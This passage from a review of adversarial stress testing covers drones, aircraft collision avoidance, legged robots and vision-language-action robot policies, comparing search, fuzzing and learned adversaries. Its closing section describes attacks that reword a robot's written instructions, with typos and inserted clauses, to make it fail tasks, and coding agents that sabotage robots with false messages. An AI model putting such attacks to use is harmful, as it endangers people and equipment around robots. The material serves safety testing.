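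The factor of 33 compares two exact sequences. It doesn't show which kind of crash happens more often, which has to be estimated separately and depends on how many similar sequences also cause a crash. If the drone crashes whenever its four gusts add up to at least 6, the probability is 0.13%, about ten times the probability of at least one gust of 4 or more. But if each of the four gusts has to reach 1.5, that crash is only about one-sixth as likely as at least one gust of 4 or more.

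Most of the attacks on observations allow any error up to a fixed size without penalty, whereas adaptive stress testing lets the adversary choose an extreme disturbance but penalizes it for doing so. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer warn that the method needs accurate models of everyone in the scene, and that the search can get stuck on one failure when a more likely one exists.

### Near collisions between aircraft

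Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS, an older collision-avoidance system. Both systems track nearby aircraft and issue instructions to climb, descend or level off, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. In the simulator, pilots obeyed the first instruction after five seconds and later ones after three. The tester controlled how they flew the rest of the time. For encounters between two aircraft, a statistical model learned from US radar records supplied the probabilities.

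The prototype came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so the researchers could not save that state and return to it later. Instead, they had the tester choose a seed at each step, a number that sets the simulator's random number generator. The same list of seeds always reproduces the same run, so the tester can use the list in place of the hidden state.

A tree search like KataGo's then explores lists of seeds. At each point it follows the seed x with the highest value of

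Q(s, x) + c · √(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Q is the estimated total reward after choosing that seed, N(s) is the number of visits to that point, N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried the seed there, and c is a constant. The second term favours rarely tried seeds. There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds a new one only when it has tried fewer than 0.5 · N(s)^0.85 at that point, which is about 25 after 100 visits. When the search reaches a new point in the tree, it finishes the run with random seeds. When the search ends, it returns the best run it has found.

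The researchers defined a failure as a near mid-air collision (within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically). The search ran 2,000 iterations on each of 100 two-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 18. It ran 1,000 iterations on each of 100 three-aircraft encounters and found near collisions in 25. The researchers started with encounters that were already likely to lead to trouble, so these figures are not accident rates. In the other encounters, a near collision may have been impossible, or the search may have missed it.

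In one near collision, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude before the pilot reacted, so the climb began from below the other aircraft. ACAS X later reversed the instruction, but the pilot's second delay left too little time, and the near collision came 36 seconds into the encounter. Checking each instruction on its own would probably not expose this problem, because the problem comes from the combined timing of the instruction, the delay and the crossing.

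In some three-aircraft encounters, ACAS X told all three pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft gained no vertical separation. The aircraft coordinate in pairs, and each had received conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew that this could happen and were working on it. Some other failures were less useful, such as those in which a pilot in level flight suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft passing above or below. Lee and colleagues think these are even rarer than their model predicts, because real pilots receive an earlier traffic warning that the simulator left out.

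The researchers ran the two systems in side-by-side simulators with the same seeds and rewarded the tester when one system failed and the other did not. For each system, they searched 2,700 encounters for near collisions that the other system avoided, and kept the ten best runs from each encounter. They found 28 such near collisions for ACAS X and 39 for TCAS. Several of these runs started from the same encounter, so it is fairer to compare the number of different starting encounters, which was 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. Larger conventional simulations also favoured ACAS X, which reduced the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

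The search also revealed a drawback of the newer design, ACAS X. It alerts pilots later than TCAS, which reduces unnecessary alerts, but in some encounters with fast climbs or descents the late warning led to a near collision that TCAS avoided. An average over millions of encounters would hide these cases.

Lee and colleagues also compared the tree search with plain random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time. Random sampling found no near collisions at any time limit they tried, while the tree search found more as the limit rose.

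### A car at a pedestrian crossing

Seeds make it possible to test a program with a hidden state, but neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances, so the search can't take a gust that nearly caused a failure and make it slightly stronger. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) compared this kind of tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network receives the relative positions and speeds and outputs the disturbances directly.

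The system under test was a simple driving program that controlled a car approaching a crossing at 25 miles per hour. The tester controlled each pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. In the table, a reward closer to zero means that the disturbances were closer to their expected values under the model.

| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: reward | Deep learning: simulator steps | Deep learning: reward |
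|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting near the car's lane | 491 million | −131 | 800,000 | −62 |
| One pedestrian, starting further back | 1.85 million | −38 | 800,000 | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

Deep learning found a better-scoring collision than tree search in every scenario. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but that is true only of the first and last scenarios. In the middle one it needed 43% as many. These percentages depend on their decision to multiply the average length of a tree search by 100, to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search took about 18,500 steps in the middle scenario, far fewer than deep learning, but about 6 and 16 times as many as deep learning in the other two.

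Much of the difference in reward comes from sensor noise. The tree search could not set the noise to exactly zero, and small errors added up over the run. With two pedestrians, one seed determined the movements of both, so the search could not make one move less erratically without changing the other's movements. Even with noise excluded from the reward calculation, the tree search's collisions scored worse.

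Koren and colleagues replaced the log-probability in the reward with −log(1 + M), where M is the distance of a disturbance from the expected one, roughly in standard deviations. This formula favours rare, large disturbances over frequent, small ones. In the drone example, the single gust of 4 scores −1.61 and the four gusts of 1.5 score −3.67, so the less likely sequence gets the higher reward. A tester who wants the most likely failure should use the log-probability instead.

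The car was at fault in only one of the three scenarios. In the middle one, the pedestrian hardly deviated from a normal walk, but the car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road. In the first and last, the pedestrian walked into the path of a car that could not be expected to avoid a collision. The method returned all three because Koren and colleagues had defined failure as any collision. They suggest counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which would require a formal rule for assigning responsibility.

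### Changing only the start

Fuzzing, a standard way to test software, avoids much of the difficulty of long sequences. The tester changes only the starting conditions, such as the position of a car or the shape of the ground, and then lets the run continue undisturbed. The process has four steps:

1. Run the policy from a collection of starting conditions, called seeds (unlike the random-number seeds in the aircraft study).
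2. Pick a seed and mutate it, by changing some of its numbers slightly.
3. Run the policy from the new start.
4. Keep the new start if it looks promising, for example because the run earned a low reward or reached unfamiliar states, and repeat.

A 200-step run might then depend on two or 15 numbers instead of a new set at every step. But fuzzing can't find a failure that requires a push halfway through the run.

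*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) compared five fuzzers with random testing. MDPFuzz uses rewards to choose which starting states to mutate. CureFuzz favours starting states that a neural network finds hard to predict, a sign that they are new. G-Model generates starting states with a diffusion model, SeqDivFuzz stops runs that resemble earlier ones, and QDFuzz looks for failures with different behaviour.

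The agents drove an underpowered car up a hill in MountainCar, walked on two legs over rough ground in BipedalWalker, and drove through traffic in CARLA. Each method had 12 hours per environment, and the researchers averaged the results over five repeats. They counted a crash only if another well-trained policy could complete the task from the same start. They grouped the crashes by the agent's movements to estimate how many kinds of crash each method found.

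| Method | MountainCar crashes | BipedalWalker crashes | BipedalWalker kinds | CARLA crashes | CARLA kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 15.8 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 13.0 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 2.0 | 140 | 7.4 |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 2.0 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 2.0 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 16.4 | 195 | 4.2 |

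MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three environments, but no method found the most kinds of crash in every environment. QDFuzz found the most kinds in BipedalWalker, though its lead was smaller than the variation between repeats, and G-Model found the most in CARLA. In MountainCar, every method scored 2.0. The grouping used to count kinds of crash needs at least two groups, so a score of 2 means that it detected almost no variety. MDPFuzz's many CARLA crashes were therefore mostly alike.

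The crash totals partly reflect how quickly each method ran tests. Kang and colleagues counted two crashes as different if either the start or the trajectory differed, so a fast method could collect thousands of similar crashes. In BipedalWalker, 5.6% of QDFuzz's tests and 3.3% of MDPFuzz's ended in a crash, but MDPFuzz ran 2.7 times as many tests. SeqDivFuzz spent so long measuring variety that it ran only about 7,400 tests there, while random testing ran about 445,000. The CARLA totals are uncertain because MDPFuzz's total varied by 55% of the mean between repeats.

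Varied starting conditions did not guarantee varied behaviour. The BipedalWalker crashes that SeqDivFuzz found covered the widest range of terrain, scoring 8.0 against 2.0 for every other method, but they scored only 2.0 for variety of movement. Different methods also rarely found crashes from the same seeds. Kang and colleagues therefore suggest combining a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with one designed for variety.

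### Searching for different failures

QDFuzz is a quality-diversity search method. The best-known method of this kind, MAP-Elites, stores tests in a grid of chosen features, like the one Betten and colleagues used, and keeps only the most damaging test in each cell. The algorithm repeatedly alters a stored test and finds the cell where the new version belongs. If the new version does more damage than the test already in that cell, it replaces that test. Tests are compared only within a cell, so one severe failure cannot displace the failures stored in other cells.

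*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies quality-diversity search to TiZero, a policy that controls a full team of eleven in simulated football. The method, MADRID, uses the ball's position as the main feature. Samvelyan's thesis, *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, describes a grid of 160 cells covering the pitch. MADRID changes a stored situation and measures TiZero's regret, which is how much better a reference policy does from the same position, so high regret shows that the situation was not hopeless. The mistakes it found included offside errors. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) uses the same kind of search to evolve ground that makes a walking controller fail in many different ways.

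The tester has to choose the grid's features, and a poor choice can hide differences that matter. A generative model can instead learn the distribution of failures from examples. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) used a diffusion model to generate over 1,000 failures for each driving scenario and compared them with failures from random simulation. In one scenario with widely scattered failures, the model scored 0.80 for coverage, which measures how much of the range of real failures the generated ones represent, and 0.89 for density, which measures how closely generated failures match common real ones. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simpler probability distribution to the most promising samples, scored 0.64 for density. The failures the diffusion model missed involved rare sideways movements after a collision.

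Khandait and colleagues use a diffusion model that generates a starting situation and the resulting run together. They multiply the probability of each pair by exp(βS), where S is a score meant to be high for failures and β sets how strongly the score changes the probabilities. Suppose that one run in 100,000 fails, and that S is 1 for failures and 0 for all other runs. With β = 10, failures make up about 18% of the samples. The method needs the real simulator only to learn the score, which saves computing time when each simulation is slow. On standard test problems, it matched or beat existing methods. But Khandait and colleagues prove that it makes failures more common only if failures tend to score higher than other runs, so a misleading score can make the search worse.

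### When is random testing good enough?

Misleading scores are common in well-trained agents. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested agents that failed in only 0.06% to 0.23% of random tests and counted how many tests each method needed to find its first failure. These are averages of 20 repeats for three of their environments:

| Method | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car |
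|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 |
| CureFuzz | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 |
| Quality-diversity search | 1,617 | 567 | 656 |

In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, every successful run earns the same 500 points, so the reward can't guide a search towards failures. In Lunar Lander, some safe landings earn low rewards and draw the search towards harmless starts. Random testing found the first failure soonest in both. In Mountain Car, low-reward starts surround the failures, so following the reward works well. But MDPFuzz's 96 tests don't include the 2,000 passing runs it needed as preparation. Including them brings its total to about the same as random testing's.

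Knowing which starting states are difficult can help more than following the reward. Lin and colleagues designed a method that first tests the starting states that look hardest, then spreads the remaining tests evenly over the gaps between them. It found its first failure after 63 tests in Cart Pole and 70 in Lunar Lander. In Mountain Car it took 444 tests, because the researchers expected failures around the middle of the valley and most were further to the right.

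Random testing is good enough when a run depends on a few starting values, the simulator is fast and failures are not extremely rare. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, it ran about 14 tests a second in MountainCar, so it would find a one-in-a-million failure in about 19 hours on average. In CARLA it ran about 200 tests an hour, so finding a failure that rare would take about seven months. Random testing is also a useful baseline for guided methods, and Kang and colleagues complain that researchers often leave it out. A guided search is usually necessary for long sequences of disturbances, because each extra step makes a chance discovery less likely.

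## Can a walking robot be made to fall by ordinary-sized disturbances?

Shi and colleagues at ETH Zurich carried out the most thorough search so far for rare failures in a walking robot. They tested ANYmal, a four-legged robot weighing about 50 kilograms, and limited the disturbances to sizes it might meet in normal work. According to *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm*, researchers have studied failure cases extensively for self-driving cars but seldom for legged robots.

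### Two controllers and three kinds of disturbance

Shi and colleagues attacked two learned controllers. The simpler one is a small open-source network that takes in 48 numbers: the commanded speeds, the body's tilt and motion, and the angles, speeds and previous targets of the twelve joints. It receives no information about the ground, has no memory, and was trained without random pushes.

The stronger controller also takes in the height of the ground around the robot and a short history of the joints, and its network carries information from one time step to the next. It rarely fails in the field, and the team that used it to walk ANYmal robots won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground competition run by the US military's research agency.

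Against the stronger controller, the adversary could use three kinds of disturbance:

| Disturbance | Limit | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Speed commands | 0.5 m/s forwards, backwards or sideways; turning at 0.5 radians (29°) per second | A careless operator or faulty navigation software |
| Error in the robot's estimate of its own orientation | 3° in roll, pitch and yaw | Sensor noise and modelling errors |
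| Force on the feet | 15 newtons, about the weight of 1.5 kg | Stumbling and slipping |

Each disturbance could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a swing from one extreme to the other took at least 0.4 seconds.

Shi and colleagues based the 3-degree limit on the robot's measured error in estimating its orientation, which peaked at almost 3 degrees when they compared its estimates with motion-capture readings on a flat indoor floor. The error tends to be larger on slippery or uneven ground. They did not alter the joint angles because modern joint sensors are almost exact. Matching the attack to real sensor errors makes it more believable than attacks that shift every input by the same ε, whether or not that input's sensor could be that wrong.

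However, they did not estimate how likely a whole sequence of disturbances is, which adaptive stress testing does. They call the risk of meeting such a failure in operation "non-negligible" but give no figure. A successful attack therefore proves that ordinary-sized disturbances can topple the robot, but not how often this will happen.

### What the adversary is paid for

The adversary is a network that receives the same observations as the controller and chooses new disturbances at every step. Its training maximises

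Σₜ γᵗ · [−1 + 0.1·g + 0.05·(ω_x² + ω_y²) + 5·Σⱼ max(0, |τⱼ|/Lⱼ − 1)] − λ · ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · …

The adversary receives the −1 at every step until the robot fails, so it does best by causing a failure quickly.

The survival penalty gives no guidance until the robot falls, so the next three terms reward progress towards a fall. The number g measures tilt and runs from −1 when the robot stands upright to 1 when it lies on its back. The ω terms are the speeds at which the body rolls and pitches, so they reward shaking. The last term compares the torque τⱼ in each joint with that joint's limit Lⱼ and rewards only the excess. A joint 20% over its limit adds 5 × 0.2 = 1 to the reward, which cancels the survival penalty for that step.

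The final term penalizes abrupt changes in the disturbances. Without it, the adversary learned to switch its disturbances between extremes, which real orientation errors seldom do. Each ‖W‖ is the most that one layer of the adversary's network can magnify a difference between two inputs, and the product of these values limits how much the whole network can magnify it. If three layers have values of 2, 3 and 1.5, a change of 0.01 in the inputs changes an output by at most 0.09. The robot's state mostly changes gradually from step to step, so a network with a small product produces gradual disturbances.

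Shi and colleagues removed parts of the objective to see which ones mattered:

| What the adversary was paid for | Training iterations until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the controller's own reward | 320 | No |
| No charge for survival | 280 | No |
| No hints for tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No hint for overloaded joints | 720 | Yes |

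The hints made training two to three times as fast, but the survival charge was essential. Using only the negated controller reward failed because a fall ends the run, and the adversary collects nothing more. While the robot walks badly, each penalty it receives is a reward for the adversary. If bad walking scores −0.2 per step, keeping the robot on its feet for another five seconds gives the adversary a reward of 50 (ignoring the discount). So the adversary learned to make the robot track its target speed poorly and strain its joints. Removing the survival charge probably failed for a similar reason, since the adversary could keep collecting reward from the hints while the robot stayed up.

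Training an adversary on the negative of the victim's reward does work for some rewards. Zhang and colleagues did this with their gradient-masked attack, which gives larger errors to the inputs that matter most. The attack made a simulated ANYmal fall in four of ten runs on flat ground, while random errors with the same limit caused no falls. The robot's reward was mostly for forward speed, with a small deduction for torque, and was about +1 in normal running. A fall ended this positive reward, so the adversary benefited from causing one. A tester who plans to negate a reward should first check whether a robot that is struggling but still upright would score above or below zero.

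### Three degrees is enough, two is not

Shi and colleagues first used a learned adversary to attack the simple controller in simulation, as the robot walked on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. The disturbances were pushes on the body of up to 100 newtons along each axis. For comparison, they ran four standard tests from earlier studies: a constant push of random strength, a random push that changed every two seconds, a push of maximum strength that changed direction every two seconds, and a single impact lasting 0.2 seconds. None of these caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The adversary toppled the robot every time, although it could push sideways in only one direction.

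A similar controller, trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without pushes, but it still fell. To compare such controllers, Shi and colleagues gradually lowered the limit on the adversary's force until the robot stayed upright. The lowest limit that still causes a fall is a useful score, but a better adversary might make the robot fall with less force.

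Shi and colleagues wanted to test the stronger controller on the real robot, where they could not apply exact forces to the feet, so they trained an adversary that used only speed commands and orientation errors. With orientation errors of up to 3 degrees, it made the simulated robot fall on flat ground. The same attack made the real robot lose its balance and start to topple, and the run was stopped early to protect the hardware. When the researchers scaled the orientation errors down to 2 degrees, both the simulated and the real robot stayed up.

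The agreement between simulation and hardware is the most valuable result in the paper, because a failure seen only in simulation might be a quirk of the simulator. But the evidence has gaps. Shi and colleagues show pictures and joint movements from the hardware test but give no success rate over repeated runs. The real robot's own estimation error presumably added to the error they introduced, so the total may have exceeded 3 degrees at times. The 2-degree test reused an attack learned at 3 degrees, and an adversary trained with a 2-degree limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

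They also trained separate adversaries for each combination of disturbances. Within the limits, commands, orientation errors and forces on the feet did not topple the robot individually, but any two together did. This controller would therefore have passed all three tests if a developer had tested each disturbance separately, as most earlier studies of legged robots had done.

In simulation, when the robot was on stairs, the adversary first turned it so that it was badly positioned at the edge, then used the stairs to make it fall. On flat ground, the adversary skipped the turn and attacked directly.

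Each training run tends to settle on one way of making the robot fail. To find others, Shi and colleagues changed the weights in the adversary's objective. With only the survival penalty, the adversary made the robot's body hit one of its front legs. With a heavier weight on torque and no reward for tilt or shaking, it overloaded a knee motor by making the robot land on a single foot. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot guarantee finding every weakness. They did not attack the 208 ground-height readings, which may also be vulnerable.

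Controllers that don't use neural networks can have the same weakness. With the same limits on commands and orientation errors, the method also toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot. That robot used model predictive control, which repeatedly calculates the best next movements from a model of the robot's physics.

### A hundred human attackers

Engineers often look for weaknesses by hand, pushing a robot and adding sensor noise. To test how well this works, Shi and colleagues invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to attack the simple controller in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the body with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to override the sideways and turning commands. After learning the controls, each had five minutes to attack.

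Three of the 100 people made the robot fall. In their successful attacks, it stayed upright for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds respectively. A learned adversary made it fall in 1.38 seconds, with the robot rolling about twice as fast as in the most violent fall caused by a person. To make the contest fairer, Shi and colleagues had hidden the joint readings from this adversary and let it change its output only five times a second.

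This is good evidence that a quick manual check will usually miss such a weakness, even in a controller trained without random pushes. It is much weaker evidence about what skilled people can do. The adversary had trained at length in simulation before it was timed, while the volunteers had five minutes both to find an attack and to carry it out. It is also hard to produce a precisely timed sequence with a joystick. A tester who had a week and could write scripts and replay the runs that nearly ended in a fall might do far better. In Go, people used the cyclic attack very effectively after studying the adversary's games, but Shi and colleagues did not show their volunteers a successful attack first.

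### Later tests on walking robots

In later simulation experiments, chosen disturbances again did far more harm than random ones of the same size. In *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) altered the observations of two four-legged robots, ANYmal and Aliengo. Random errors reduced the robots' reward by less than 2%, while a trained attack with full access to the controller's network reduced it by 34% for Aliengo and 45% for ANYmal. The attack concentrated on the body's orientation and the front legs. It also made falls more common, but the researchers count falls per control step, so their figures do not show the share of runs that ended in a fall.

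Humanoids seem to have the same weakness. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) attacked controllers for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. The adversary could distort the sensor readings, the network's outputs and the strength of the motors, within the same range as the random variation used in training. It was penalized for every step on which it intervened, so it had to be selective. A controller trained with random variation succeeded in 94.4% of runs under random variation and in none under the attack. In one run, the adversary did nothing while the robot walked on flat ground, then intervened briefly as it was about to climb some stairs. The attack could alter more parts of the system than the one on ANYmal, and its limits came from training settings instead of measured errors, so the 0% success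 rate does not mean that ordinary faults would have the same effect.

In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), coding agents attacked a simulated G1 by writing programs that sent it false messages. The robot completed a three-metre walk in all eight clean runs, but the attacks disrupted 30 of 40 undefended runs. Some attacks gradually raised a false tilt reading until the robot fell. A defence that rejected readings above 0.35 radians (20 degrees) did not stop them, because the early part of the rise stayed within the limit. These errors can be far larger than 3 degrees, and the attacker needs access to the robot's internal messages, so the experiment tests sabotage more than everyday faults. A person can read the attacking program and see what it does, which is a practical advantage over a neural adversary.

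None of these later attacks ran on a real robot, but there is some support from industry. Ovinnikov, Sutter and colleagues (2026) work at ANYbotics, the company that makes ANYmal. They write in *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* that rare but serious failures can persist in learned walking controllers with high average performance.

Many developers still test with fixed disturbances. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures for a four-legged robot in 200 runs each with a 50-newton push, a sudden loss of friction, a 300-millisecond loss of perception and a 10-centimetre drop. Shi and colleagues' simple controller also passed every fixed test, so passing such tests does not rule out a damaging sequence of disturbances.

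Fixed tests can still reveal weaknesses that an adversary would miss, because an adversary searches only among the disturbances it is given. *SONIC-K1* (2026) describes a learned controller for a small humanoid that stayed up in at least 97% of simulated runs with weakened motors, triple the usual sensor noise or pushes up to three times as strong as in training. It stayed up in 98.5% of runs with a 20-millisecond delay, but in only 56% with a 40-millisecond delay. Shi and colleagues' adversary had no control over delay, so it could not have found this kind of weakness.

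### Drones and aircraft

The evidence on flight is more mixed, and some failures can be found without an adversary. *Statistical Turbulence and High-Fidelity Disturbance Fields for Quadrotor Flight Control* (2026) tested learned drone controllers in simulated turbulence. The worst crashed in 14% of runs at a mean wind speed of only 4 metres per second. The motors did not reach full thrust in any of the 6,750 test runs, so the wind had not overpowered the drones. In the comparison across wind speeds, one conventional controller never crashed, while another crashed in more than half of its runs at 2 metres per second.

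Tampering with a drone's commands does more damage. In *ASGARD*, Salehi and Pattabiraman (2026) changed the commands between a learned controller and the motors. With one of the four commands corrupted, the controller completed 40% of missions and crashed in 47%, and with all four corrupted it completed none. Like the false messages to the humanoid, this attack requires the attacker to have broken into the software.

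A simple attack can be stronger than a learned one. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) describes an adversary that learned when to jam the control signal of a simulated drone. Its advantage over simple jamming schedules was largest against a conventional controller. Against one learned controller, it needed an average of 0.65 seconds of jamming to cause a failure, compared with 0.92 seconds for regular bursts. Against some other learned controllers, regular bursts needed less jamming time than the adversary because they happened to coincide with the controller's readings. Testing with only the learned attack would have overestimated how much jamming those controllers could take.

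The mildest effect appears in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), which tested a learned controller against errors in the assumed physics of the aircraft. Over 1,000 trials of each kind, the aircraft's greatest distance from its planned path averaged 6.50 metres with random errors and 8.02 metres with errors chosen by an adversary, an increase of 23%. Training against an adversary may explain some of this controller's resilience, but a comparison controller also did only 22% worse under the chosen errors. Drifting eight metres off course is not directly comparable to a robot toppling, because the aircraft can still recover.

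## How are robots that act from camera images and instructions tested?

The walking robots and drones described so far take in joint angles, speeds and ground heights. A robot arm that clears a table also needs to see the table and be told what to do. A vision-language-action model is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", and outputs movements. Because the instruction is readable text, a tester can attack it with methods developed for chatbots. Those methods don't work on the scene, which the tester has to rearrange in a simulator or by hand, or on the motion, which is a stream of numbers.

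### Learning from demonstrations

Most of these policies learn by imitating recordings of a task done well, not from rewards. Each recording contains an instruction, the camera images and the expert's movements. Training makes the expert's movements as probable as possible, which Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SABER*, write as minimising

L = −Σₜ log π(a*ₜ | o₁ … oₜ, x, a₁ … aₜ₋₁)

averaged over all recordings. Here x is the instruction, the o's are the images so far, the a's are the earlier actions and a*ₜ is what the expert did at step t. A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum at that step, and one that gives it 0.9 adds 0.11.

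This formula doesn't penalise breaking a glass or ignoring the instruction. If every recording of a kitchen shows somebody picking up the same mug, a policy can imitate the recordings perfectly without using the instruction. Imitation also doesn't produce the value estimate that many attacks on game-playing agents relied on.

The models produce movements in different ways. OpenVLA, an open-source model, outputs them as tokens, one at a time, the way a language model outputs words. π0.5 joins a pretrained vision-language model to a second network that turns random noise into a short run of continuous movements. World-action models also predict video to learn how the scene will change. General-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude can also control a robot by calling software tools that move the arm.

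### Rewording the instruction

Wu and colleagues trained a language model to attack other models by editing their instructions. It has three sets of editing tools. One makes typing errors, such as "plck" for "pick" or "rnug" for "mug", another changes whole words, and the third inserts a clause, such as an extra constraint or a request to verify something. The attacker chooses where to make each edit before making it, and can make only a limited number of edits.

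The frozen victim does the task once with the original instruction and once with the edited one. The attacker's reward is R − λP, where R measures the harm done, P measures how visible the edits are, and λ sets the balance between them. R can measure task failure, needlessly long runs, or extra violations such as collisions and excessive force. For task failure, the attacker gets credit only if the victim succeeded with the original instruction. Training runs several attacks on the same task and reinforces those that received higher rewards than the others. The attacker needs only black-box access to the victim.

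Wu and colleagues chose to attack six models that normally complete over 90% of the tasks in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm. On average, the attacks reduced success by 20.6%, made runs 55% longer and increased violations by 33%. They also changed less than half as many characters as attacks by GPT models without this training.

A longer run is not always a fault, since an obedient robot will take longer if the attacker adds a request to verify each step. Failures caused by the misspelling "rnug" are better evidence of a weakness, because a person would know what the writer meant.

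### Robots that see the request and ignore it

A policy can also withstand an instruction attack only because it wasn't using the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested for this by keeping the scene unchanged and asking for a different object that the robot could see and reach. They tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA. In the table, the "usual" object is the one named in the original instruction.

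| Policy and setting | Reached for requested object | Completed task with it | Reached for usual object | Completed task with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
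| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

All four policies completed more than 98% of these simulated tasks when given the original instructions. A developer who saw only those scores would conclude that the policies follow instructions well.

The policies do respond to language, however. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the names of objects with random nouns, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the robot still did the original task. In one group of LIBERO tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 96.6% with random nouns and to 64.9% with an unrelated sentence. In another group, called Goal, it fell from 98.0% to 81.5% with random nouns and to 11.7% with an unrelated sentence. The Goal tasks all take place in the same scene, so the policy can't identify the task from the image alone and has to rely more on the instruction.

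The researchers then trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activations, and these identified the requested object with high accuracy. They also converted the activations of intermediate layers into movements and found that changing the instruction changed the planned action, most of all when the new instruction was an unrelated sentence. But the instruction contributed much less than the images to the final action, and attention from the new object's name could stay on the old object. The networks mostly didn't use the information the probes found, since a probe can show only that a network contains information.

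This makes the results of any instruction test harder to interpret. A policy that still succeeds when its instruction contains typing errors may understand the misspelled text or may be ignoring it, and only a valid request for something else can show which. Valle and colleagues use the same principle when they tell a robot *not* to do its task.

### Predicting failures from edited pictures

Policies that imitate demonstrations are often fragile when the lighting changes, an unfamiliar object appears or the target moves. It is hard to predict from the training data which changes will cause a policy to fail, and testing each one on a real robot is slow and expensive. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) aimed to find these weaknesses without running the robot in the altered conditions.

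The RoboART method starts with camera images recorded in normal conditions. A generative image editor changes one aspect of the scene at a time, such as the lighting. An anomaly detector then measures how unusual each edited image is for the policy under test. The detector is specific to that policy because an image that is unusual for one policy may be ordinary for another. RoboART uses these measurements to predict the policy's success rate in each condition.

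Majumdar and colleagues then checked the predictions by running more than 500 trials on real hardware under twelve altered conditions. The predicted and actual success rates differed by less than 19 percentage points on average, so a robot with a predicted success rate of 60% could easily have a real one of 40% or 80%. Some of the difference is measurement noise, because 500 trials over twelve conditions is only about 40 per condition. Errors of this size are acceptable when deciding which conditions to test or train for first, but too large when deciding whether a robot is safe to use.

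The researchers also collected new demonstrations in conditions where RoboART had predicted the policy would perform poorly. Fine-tuning on them raised performance to between two and seven times the baseline. A success rate can rise sevenfold only if it starts below about 14%, so the policy must have been failing almost every time in the conditions where it improved most.

An unusual input doesn't always cause a failure, as Gleave and colleagues found with randomly moving opponents, so the hardware trials are essential evidence that unusual inputs predict failure for these policies. RoboART also uses edited images from runs that went normally. If poor light makes the arm miss by a centimetre and knock over a cup, the edited images will show the poor light but not the fallen cup.

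### Putting a hazard in the arm's way

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, looked for dangerous movements instead of failed tasks. They kept the instruction and the original objects, and added one hazardous or fragile object to a simulated scene. The formal aim is to choose the starting scene s′ that solves

maximise E[C(τ)] subject to E[R(τ)] ≥ δ

where τ is the trajectory, C is the cost of unsafe behaviour, R is the task reward and δ is the least reward that counts as success. The constraint is there to exclude scenes in which nobody could do the task.

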